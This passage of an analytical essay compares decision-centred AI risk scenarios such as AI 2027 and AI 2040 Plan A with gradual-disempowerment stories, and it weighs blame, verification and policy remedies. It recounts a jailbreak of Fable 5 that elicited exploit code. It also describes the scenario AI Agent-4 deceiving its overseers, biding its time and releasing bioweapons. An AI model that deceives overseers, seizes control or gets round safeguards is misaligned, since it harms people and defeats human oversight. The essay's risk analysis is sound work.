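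Somebody still has to decide to change the conditions for all ten actors. A legislature or regulator that raised every actor's probability of acting safely from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the risk by about 56 percentage points, roughly 14 times as much as making one actor perfectly safe. So a structural explanation can increase the importance of certain decision-makers, even if it reduces the importance of each competitor.

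Those decision-makers may face a coordination problem of their own. If three governments had to act together and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing, they would succeed only one time in eight. Averaged over success and failure, the risk would fall from 65 to 58 per cent.

### An order that took two models offline

In June 2026, one government office made a decision of this kind about Anthropic. The company had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, as Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

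The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

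Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Both models were available again the next day.

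With this order, one office took a leading company's newest products away from their users within hours. That gives some support to Davidson's doubts that leaders would all lose their power. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few users could have come to depend on it. Shutting down AI that ran hospitals and power grids would be much harder.

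The order may also have influenced Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. But the government might have made the request anyway, because an executive order of 2 June had already set up an officially voluntary testing programme. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that programme amounted to compulsory approval from the start.

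Much of the original danger remained. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. The order did not apply to those models or stop companies from training more capable ones. In terms of the ten-actor model, the order made one actor safer in one respect and perhaps a second more careful.

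It also left companies without public rules that applied to all of them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the government's approach as a series of interventions in particular cases. In its summary of *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the Atlantic Council warned that, until Congress acted, officials could suspend a company's main products with little notice. The administration reportedly completed a framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. They also could not tell whether it set the same conditions for every developer or let officials keep deciding case by case.

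If officials do decide case by case, the outcomes depend heavily on who those officials are. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve a favoured company's model while holding back a competitor's. Kemp's concern about secretive, unchecked power therefore applies to governments that restrain AI companies as well as to the companies.

### Many hands and blame

Even this short episode has several candidates for blame. The Commerce Department wrote the order, and Anthropic chose how to comply with it. American users lost access although the order named only foreigners. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the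 order a misunderstanding and says that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the whole, and each can blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Critch's agent-focused explanation of the production web has the same difficulty, because it involves many significant contributors and no main cause.

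The ten-actor model helps to explain why people may disagree about whether a disaster had a culprit. In 59 per cent of its disasters, exactly one actor takes the dangerous step, and that actor's restraint would have prevented the disaster. But nobody could have known beforehand which of the ten it would be, and making any one of them safe would have reduced the risk by only 4 percentage points. In the other 41 per cent, two or more actors take the step, and none of them could have prevented the disaster by holding back alone.

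Stronger pressure makes a single culprit rarer. If each actor has only a 0.5 probability of holding back, disaster is almost certain, and 1 per cent of disasters have exactly one actor to blame.

In the model, the excuse that someone else would have done it is also only partly valid. When each of the ten actors holds back with probability 0.9, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will take the step. The excuse is then often true, but an actor who takes the step still raises the chance of disaster from 61 to 100 per cent. When the probability is 0.5, the excuse is true 99.8 per cent of the time.

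An AI company that causes a disaster bears some blame for it, even if a competitor would have caused one anyway. If two arsonists set fire to the same house, both are guilty, although either fire alone would have destroyed it. A company that knowingly takes a step that could by itself cause a disaster is in a similar position.

The production web is a harder case because no single company's decision to automate would be enough to cause the disaster. A manager who automates to avoid bankruptcy contributes very little to the outcome and has few alternatives. A company that lobbies against industry-wide safety rules, or a government that loosens its rules to attract business, has more choice and does more harm because it helps to preserve the pressure on everyone else. The strongest case for blame is against people who understood the danger and could have changed the conditions but did not try.

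The public may assign blame differently. Jedlička suggests that whom the public holds responsible for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Public anger can push governments to act, but if it falls on one company for something the whole industry does, governments may punish that company and leave its competitors under the same pressure to do it.

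## What each kind of story shows and hides

Because blame is hard to divide, the same disaster can be told as a crime by one company or as the result of habits shared across the industry. Retelling each kind of story in the style of the other helps separate the events from how they are told.

### The committee vote as a structural event

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, six of the ten committee members vote to keep using Agent-4. If the other four members, the evidence and DeepCent's two-month lag stayed the same, reversing the decision would require replacing at least two of those six, because one changed vote would only make a tie.

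Whether two votes change depends on where the newcomers come from. If they hold the same jobs, read the same briefings and share the same fear of losing to China, each newcomer might have only a 10 per cent chance of voting to slow down. If people in those jobs are divided, the chance might be 40 per cent, the same as the share of the original committee that voted that way. The table gives the chance of a majority for slowing down, assuming the newcomers decide independently.

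| Members replaced | Each newcomer 10% likely to vote for a slowdown | Each newcomer 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 52% |
| 6 | 11% | 77% |

At 10 per cent, the vote is barely a decision, because the committee fails to slow down almost nine times in ten even after all six have gone. A historian could fairly blame the race with China. At 40 per cent, who the members are matters a great deal. So whether the vote is structural or decision-centred depends on a number that *AI 2027* does not give. Its two opposite 6–4 votes suggest that people in these jobs are divided, but those totals are invented.

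Company leaders and officials sit on the committee, while the researchers who want to stop Agent-4 only brief it. Replacing two executives with two of those researchers would have been enough to change the decision. The contract that set up the committee may therefore have mattered as much as anything said at the meeting, although the plot covers it only briefly.

The structural version also shows how little the better vote achieves by itself. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the scenario's writers, Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that would still go well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They had trouble writing one that seemed realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were so hard to make. This suggests that a vote can't gain much time while the race continues, though it is only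 evidence of what a few well-informed people could imagine.

After the vote, the race ending of AI 2027 is also largely structural. Some officials refuse to use Agent-5 and lose out to rivals who use it. The same competitive pressure drives the companies in Critch's production web.

The structural version leaves out the dissent. In the original, four members vote against the majority, and a whistleblower risks a career to leak the memo. In a calculation about average newcomers, such people are just noise. Anyone who might one day hold such a seat or memo would learn more from the original.

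### The production web as a chain of decisions

The production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* can be retold as three decisions. In the first, a company's board retires its last human manager on generous terms. Software already runs most of the company, and the manager mainly approves what it recommends. The company then closes deals faster, and its competitors notice.

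A few years later, an official in a country that wants investment decides to waive the requirement that automated companies explain how their spending benefits society. Companies move in, the economy booms, and stricter countries loosen their own rules to keep up.

Finally, somebody takes the companies to court. The judge applies the consumer welfare standard, under which American courts judge a business practice by whether it harms consumers, for example by raising prices. The companies win because prices have fallen.

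Critch's story has the elements of all three scenes, but he describes them as trends. Rewriting them as decisions shows that the three choices differ greatly in influence. If the board had kept its manager, another board would soon have retired its own. The official had more influence, because the decision affected a whole country's rules, but another country could have offered the same waiver.

The judge is in a different position, because no competitor can take over the case if the ruling goes the other way. A decision by a country's highest court would affect every company there at once, and a legislature could go further and replace the standard. Critch mentions the standard in a single sentence, as a reason why lawsuits fail, so a reader could easily miss that people made this rule and could change it.

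A broader standard would still need evidence of harm, which is scarce while the companies are selling cheap goods. The companies could also move abroad. So the ruling would probably help most if it came early, when there was least reason to expect it.

The retelling has drawbacks too. It needs a first board, which makes the thousands of companies that copied it look like bystanders. It also depends on hindsight. The directors thought they were deciding about one manager's retirement, and the judge was deciding about prices. Nobody in any of the three scenes was asked whether humanity should give up control of the economy, so a reader would be wrong to blame them for choosing that.

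### The two kinds side by side

The table compares typical examples. Some stories, such as the flash war, fit neither column neatly.

| | Decision-centred scenarios | Agentless stories |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears | Executives, officials, researchers and particular AI systems | Companies, boards, regulators and markets |
| Ordinary people and smaller countries | An audience that can apply pressure | Workers, customers and voters who lose influence; countries that compete to attract companies |
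| Time scale | Months around a decision, with dates | Usually years or decades, often without dates |
| Warning signs | Test results, a leaked memo | Trends that can look like progress |
| What counts as failure | Takeover or extinction | Permanent loss of influence, even in comfort |
| Can anyone check it? | The run-up, yes; the effect of the choice, hardly | Separate links in the argument, if someone measures them |
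| Mistake it invites | Waiting for a dramatic moment | Fatalism |

The cast affects which explanations come to mind. A reader who has followed a chief executive through a crisis will ask why that person gave in, while a reader who has read only about "companies" will ask what pushes companies. Each cast also has gaps. Critch's story opens with researchers who publish the algorithm behind the management software. Everything later depends on their work, but they never reappear, and he doesn't discuss whether they should have published it. In *AI 2027*, customers and investors have little influence on the central decision, although their money pays for the data centres.

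Ordinary people in *AI 2027* mostly protest, answer polls and lose jobs. In the slowdown ending, Congress sends some payments to displaced workers. America's allies are furious to learn that the US has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. Some European leaders later call for an independent AI project, but Europe is too far behind, and the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily". This may be realistic if two countries control most of the computing power. But it gives most of the world's population no role in events, even though both superpowers in the story want Taiwanese chips.

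Agentless stories give these people a larger part, since the plot is about their loss of influence as workers, customers and voters, though it doesn't portray them any more vividly as individuals. Smaller countries also matter more in the production web, because any of them can undermine stricter rules elsewhere.

*The future of AI* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, shows how much the choice of actors depends on who is writing. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. In Plateau, progress stalls, American investment dries up and Europe catches up, with one member state's leading company almost matching the Americans and Chinese. In Big AI, internal divisions stall Europe, and a few dominant companies consolidate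 control.

The two endings of Plateau diverge on the result of a training run, not on a vote. In early 2027 a company called FrontierAI gambles on a run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending the result is disappointing, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other the run succeeds, and four months later a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model with safeguards against misuse. A research group breaks the safeguards in December, and hackers then use the model for a wave of ransomware attacks that overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

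People make important choices in both endings, but the endings differ because a technical method works in one and fails in the other. Nobody chooses whether the method works, and competition doesn't determine it either. Stories built around decisions or social processes can easily leave out this kind of luck. *AI 2027* also relies on it, since its slowdown ending works only because a good alignment method is found in time.

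A writer who has to fill in each month of a story can't skip the hard part, but may make events too orderly. Lifland explains on AXRP that if something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would therefore produce two years without a shock, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent. The team tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more shocks.

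The same error can occur on a larger scale in a gradual story, because many wars, inventions and changes of government could happen during the decades its smooth trend covers. Kasirzadeh avoids this error by including many smaller disruptions.

In both kinds of story, the most misleading sign is that nothing bad is happening, so their warning signs are more alike than the table suggests. After the vote in *AI 2027*'s race ending, people remember earlier fears about bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes that never came true, and they dismiss the new critics as Luddites. By 2029, people trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal, although it is only waiting until it is surer of winning. In the production web, the early signs are real economic gains, with low prices and rapid growth.

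They differ more on what counts as failure. By late 2029 in the race ending, most diseases have cures and nobody is poor. People who no longer work receive a luxurious basic income, and political leaders lead in appearance only. Measured by deaths, the catastrophe comes in mid-2030, when the AI releases its biological weapons. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with an irreversible loss of human influence, so by their standard the catastrophe has happened before the weapons are released.

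Their definition also makes the slowdown ending look worse. In that ending, the five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials on the enlarged committee must all approve any change to the rules that govern the AI. Some humans are still in control, but most people have about as much say as they would in a gradual disempowerment story where a few owners stay in charge.

### What could count against each story

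Critics can check a dated forecast, and AI Futures Project has checked its own since publishing *AI 2027*. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past estimates of when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought this was as likely as not, was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, the end of 2029 by August, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

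AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found that real progress had been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The prediction that the leading Chinese company would be about six months behind was also close, as the team measured the gap at about seven. But as far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it has by then in the scenario.

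The team's largest error was expecting a poll to show more people naming AI as an important problem. The poll result did not change, although the team believes people were paying much more attention to AI than a year before. This matters more than a missed benchmark score would, because the slowdown vote depends partly on public anger. If people worry about AI without ranking it above prices or immigration, politicians may feel less pressure than the story requires.

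Some scenarios that give dates do worse, such as European Plateau, in which progress in AI capabilities levels off by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, itself a fast scenario.

These checks test the events leading up to the decision, so even a perfect score would not show that the committee's choice determined the outcome. To test that, researchers would need many similar crises in which committees chose differently. The closest substitutes are war games and historical cases.

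The team has also made its forecasts easier to defend by predicting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It made this change after finding that its members had been making different assumptions about this. If a government slowed AI down and a milestone arrived late, the forecast would not be wrong. This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question, but the forecasts now leave out whether anyone chooses to slow down, which is the focus of a decision-centred scenario.

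The AI Futures Project complained in January that several newspapers had described 2027 as a confident prediction, or had exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. The scenario's title probably made this worse. Lifland says on AXRP that the team tried to get the main points right and accepted that many details were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals in the story, which it gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

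A gradual story avoids such embarrassment by naming no date, but this means that years without a disaster are almost no evidence against it, and waiting for it to fail could take a lifetime. Suppose someone gives two separate theories a 50 per cent chance each of being right. The first implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster within five years, and the second implies a 1 per cent chance each year. After five years without a disaster, belief in the first should fall to 33 per cent, but belief in the second should fall only to 49 per cent.

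Its separate links are easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by taxes on AI to neglect their citizens. Researchers could check this by tracking how much of each government's revenue comes from taxes on wages and how often its policies follow majority opinion. If wage taxes fell from most of the revenue to a small part of it in several countries, and those governments were just as responsive ten years later, this would count heavily against the argument.

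Economists could test Critch's control loop by tracking market shares. If capable management software became cheap and human-run companies still held their market share for years, the competitive pressure would be weaker than he supposes. Economists could also estimate what proportion of trade between automated companies ends in something a person buys. If that proportion held steady as automation spread, the companies would not be forming a closed loop.

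Kasirzadeh's hypothesis implies that as smaller harms accumulate, societies should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. Cyberattacks and power cuts happen often enough to measure this. Faster recovery in the countries that use AI most would be evidence against the hypothesis, though those countries might recover faster because they are richer.

Defenders of a gradual story could answer any of these results by saying that the predicted effects haven't appeared yet, so both sides would need to agree in advance on how long to wait. They would also have to accept that showing human-run companies lose ground would support one step in Critch's argument, but would not show that the automated companies go on to use up the oxygen.

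### What researchers thought in 2020

Experts have not settled which kind of story is more likely. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received answers from 75. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several explanations.

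| Explanation | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together (Christiano, part II) | 10–12.5% |
| Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure (Christiano, part I) | 10–12.5% |
| A war between humans that AI made worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | 10–12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

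The researchers disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. For every explanation, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of the researchers gave at least three explanations a probability of 10 per cent or less. The researchers were also not confident in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale where 0 meant choosing at random and 6 meant being as certain as they would be about the probabilities for a fair die.

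Since entering the field, 69 per cent of the researchers had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of the single hostile AI, then the best-known scenario. Some may have done so because they came to think other disasters would happen first, without finding this one any less plausible in itself. The median researcher still gave half of the probability to the three explanations in which misaligned AI takes control.

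The researchers answered before Critch published the production web and more than four years before the paper on gradual disempowerment, so neither was on the list. Clarke and colleagues also didn't ask whether anyone's choice would settle the outcome. A single hostile AI, for example, could win because a committee chose to trust it or because nobody was paying attention. One participant was unsure whether to count disasters that more AI might have prevented, such as a nuclear war, and Clarke and colleagues agreed that they should have made this clear.

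### Waiting for the moment, or giving up

A story with a climactic vote can lead real officials to wait for a memo, an emergency meeting and two clear options, and to treat everything before that as preparation. But on a structural reading of the vote, the committee's membership and the size of China's lag could settle the outcome before the committee meets.

Agentless stories make it easier to give up. On 19 October 2026, 21 months after the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, CBS News published an article on gradual disempowerment under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The headline writer still expected readers not to know the idea. *AI 2027* had reached a wide audience much faster. On AXRP, Lifland attributed this to scenarios feeling more real than abstract arguments and being easier to read to the end.

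The next day, Landymore's Futurism article *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) reported on the CBS interviews. One was with Jay Chooi, the founder of Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace. Chooi puts gradual disempowerment at the top of his list and says that "a lot of people feel very powerless" because solving it would take an effort by the whole of society.

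Critch does not share that fatalism. He writes that he thinks the problems in his stories are tractable, and that he left out solutions so that readers would first accept that the problems exist. But his three slow versions all end in extinction, which may lead readers to conclude that no other ending is possible. According to Lifland, the *AI 2027* team added a second ending partly because a single one would have made them seem more certain than they were. An agentless story could also have a second ending, for example a version of the production web in which the court rules the other way.

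Landymore also had to find characters for a story that has none. The article's examples include students who let ChatGPT do their homework and a hiker stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. These cases are easy to picture, and readers can respond by changing their own habits. But Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with employers and governments that stop needing people, and a student who writes every essay unaided could still graduate into an economy that doesn't need that skill.

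## Which interventions each kind of story supports

A remedy has to act on whatever causes the disaster. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, ten people with poor evidence make a bad choice, so giving them better evidence or having more people share the decision would help. In Critch's production web, a well-informed board that slowed down would still lose business to companies that automate faster, so preventing the disaster means changing the incentives companies compete under.

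### Helping the people who decide

In *AI 2027*, Congress hears of the danger only after Agent-4 is already guarding OpenBrain's network. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that leading companies publish how far they have automated their own research, so that outsiders can forecast what is coming. Under such a rule, Congress could have started asking questions months before the committee met.

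The public learns about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo. Suppose 20 researchers know about a danger, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that at least one reports it is 33 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 88 per cent. But if the company had already removed 15 of the 20, the same protection for the remaining five would raise it to only 41 per cent. OpenBrain does push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, so a law that protected people only after they spoke up would come too late for many of them.

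Other measures would limit what a small group can do with its power. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests a law that lets the US government stop companies from automating AI research at full speed. The president would make the decisions, and the Supreme Court or a congressional committee would oversee them. This oversight would make the power harder to abuse, but it could also delay good decisions.

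None of this answers the argument for continuing in the race ending, that DeepCent is only two months behind. An agreement with China could.

### What the governments do in Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about such an agreement, in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the American government makes wise choices because the writers decided it would, while other governments behave as the writers think they really would. The six authors put the chance of something like the scenario happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

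AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The new president could let the companies race, slow them by the few months that America's lead allows, sabotage Chinese AI as well, or try to shut down AI development altogether. Instead, the president offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, and all new training stops while they negotiate. Other countries with AI programmes or chip factories join over the next year or two.

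When training resumes, the deal limits how much companies can use AI to speed up AI research. They must publish what happens in their training data centres, including their methods and alignment techniques, but customers' conversations stay private. Companies in several countries can then catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapses, governments destroy the computers built since it began, so that a new race would start with roughly as much computing power as there was before the deal.

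In the AI 2040 Plan A scenario, companies do not publish their models' weights. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two reasons from the scenario: terrorists could strip out a model's safeguards, and a secret project could use the model for AI research.

The United States and China each regulate their own companies, so the two governments have to bargain when their regulators disagree. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety tests mean little if a model can pick up new abilities later. The American president and Xi Jinping shout at and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

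### How each side checks the other

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help locate the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects to find 98.5 per cent of them. The two countries move these chips to sites where each can inspect the other's equipment and monitor its use.

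The monitoring technology would take another year or two to prepare. Kokotajlo's team expects it to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government and industry set up a consortium to develop such tools. Publishing the training records provides a further check, since rival companies and academics could spot a dangerous experiment that a visiting inspector missed.

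A government could still build a secret project from the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. The team estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, about five times as fast. If the same rule holds for smaller amounts, an explosion that would take the open projects a year would take a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the computing power about 19 years, which roughly fits the team's own estimate of more than a decade.

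In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in months, and so should worry even more about having no deal.

A much more efficient algorithm could undermine the scheme, because hidden chips might then be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another participant noted that if only the two governments knew of such an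 algorithm, either could run it without telling the other.

### Why superintelligence arrives in 2040

In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The governments first slow progress by raising a shared limit on AI capabilities in small steps. In the mid-2030s they halt progress at systems about as good as the best human experts.

Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, where other companies' AIs monitor everything the systems do. These precautions might contain an AI at this level, though probably not a superintelligence. Researchers use the time to make the systems honest, then assign up to billions of copies to work on aligning something smarter. By about 2040 this work has succeeded, and the governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after. If the research had failed,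 the pause could have continued.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allowed only about three months for this work. Kokotajlo now says it would probably take more than a year, and that human researchers without AI might not finish it in ten years.

The governments don't wait much longer, because the deal might not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50. While they waited, a secret project would keep advancing, and better chips and algorithms would let smaller and smaller groups train dangerous models.

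The exact year matters less than the order of events. Kokotajlo describes ten years as a round number close to what the team's modelling suggested. Astral Codex Ten says the scenario places superintelligence soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that people should be willing to wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise it.

According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon enough to justify these burdens. If so, a ban on intelligence explosions would itself do little harm, because companies couldn't start one anyway. But they would still lose their trade secrets, and governments would have built an intrusive inspection system for nothing.

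### Would anyone destroy the computers?

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" for enforcement. New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips need codes from the United States. The United States also builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, where the other country can seize them with less risk of a world war.

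If this threat fails, Davidson writes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as at the start of the deal, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the team's rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The deal would then have made the race far more dangerous than before.

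Davidson also doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, a country that punishes cheating expects to lose its own data centres in return, which gives it a reason to ignore the cheating. China's economy could not easily bear the loss. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but if both sides destroyed their new computers it would have only a tenth as much.

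The 80,000 Hours interviewer put this objection to Kokotajlo, who answered that the high cost is deliberate. He said governments should not destroy each other's computers over a tariff, but he expects them to do it if the alternative looks even worse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted after the scenario came out, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether a rival's AI research is dangerous. It also criticises the plan for giving the two governments no procedure for settling disputes before they use the switch. Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement is better than none.

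Davidson suggests one possible fix: letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that cheats, without asking a human first. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also recreate Critch's flash war, with data centres as the targets. One false alarm could destroy most of the new economy in both countries.

Davidson leans towards a different plan, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. This plan would leave less to fight over if the deal broke down, but better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres and might produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read. He remains sympathetic to Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A.

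### A decision that changes the conditions

Plan A is a decision-centred remedy because it begins with a choice by two leaders, but it works by removing every company's reason to hurry. In the ten-actor model, this corresponds to making all ten actors more careful at once.

Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States could start slowing AI development alone. He suggests making companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half. By his rough estimate, the change would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects Chinese developers to slow down too, because they copy many American methods. If he is right, who takes part in the AI race matters more than Critch's account would suggest, since restraint by the leader would also slow its followers.

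Plan A would also create many of the conditions for gradual disempowerment. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which Astral Codex Ten says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The state no longer needs their work or taxes. The plan relies on open AI research and honest AI advisers to help voters keep control of their governments.

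Some of the plan's safeguards could weaken them instead. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan guarantees only 100,000 chips' worth of computing, out of a possible 100 billion, on which providers keep no record of customers' conversations. Governments could therefore monitor almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that governments would be able to monitor people even more if the race continued.

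### Changing what competition rewards

Critch's two structural remedies are to reduce competitive pressure and to give companies better ways to cooperate. The pressure could be reduced without banning automation. In the simple selection model, if a tax or safety rule cut automated firms' growth advantage to a tenth of its size, human-run firms would take ten times as long to lose half the market. This would give people more time to notice problems and change course.

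Cooperation could help the boards in Critch's example, which stop checking their software because the checks slow them down. Each board would keep the checks if its rivals did too, so the companies could sign a contract that takes effect only once companies with, say, 80 per cent of the market have signed. Competition law might be an obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. A new company could also refuse to sign and grow faster than those that did, so the contract would probably need government support.

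In his 2024 essay on health technology, Critch proposes building up industries that look after people as another way to change what the economy rewards. These industries need human customers, so if healthcare, farming, education and others like them grew as fast as the rest of the automated economy, powerful companies would have a commercial reason to oppose a future without humans. This remedy needs no treaty, but it works only if those industries keep up with companies that sell mainly to machines.

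Kulveit and colleagues group their remedies under four aims. The first is to measure human influence, for instance by tracking how much income people earn from work, how much popular culture they still create and whether they can understand new laws without help from AI. Tracking these things would make it harder to mistake rising wealth for continued human control, though it would not stop the decline in that influence.

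Another aim is to limit AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict AI systems from owning property, and tax AI revenue to support people's participation in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules would give up some of AI's benefits, and that companies would have more reason to evade them as more benefits were lost. A country that applied them alone might also fall behind.

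"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. This aim can conflict with limiting AI influence. Delegates could help people keep up with automated institutions, but they would also move more of politics into conversations between AIs.

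Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on aligning whole systems. Engineers aligning one AI with its user can ask the user what they want, but an economy or a state serves millions of people who disagree, and it also shapes what they want. They say nobody has yet described convincingly how such systems could use very capable AI and still answer to people. Without such a description, it is hard to tell whether a tax or an oversight rule is helping or only delaying the loss of human influence.

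### Fewer developers or more

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* reduces racing among American companies but leaves one small committee in charge. Plan A spreads similar AI among companies in several countries, which makes it harder for any one group to dominate the others. But Davidson notes that the number of projects able to start a rapid intelligence explosion then rises throughout the 2030s.

A rough model shows the trade-off. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and one such loss is enough to cause disaster. Suppose also that each developer's leaders have a 30 per cent chance of being willing to seize power, but can succeed only if all the other developers' leaders join them. The last column assumes that inspections cut each developer's chance of losing control to 1 per cent.

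| Developers | Someone loses control | Leaders seize power | Either disaster | Either, with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 34% | 31% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | almost 0% | 40% | 10% |

Without inspections, having three developers is safer than having one or ten. Inspections make even ten developers safer than three without inspections. They hardly help when there is only one developer, because its leaders are the main danger.

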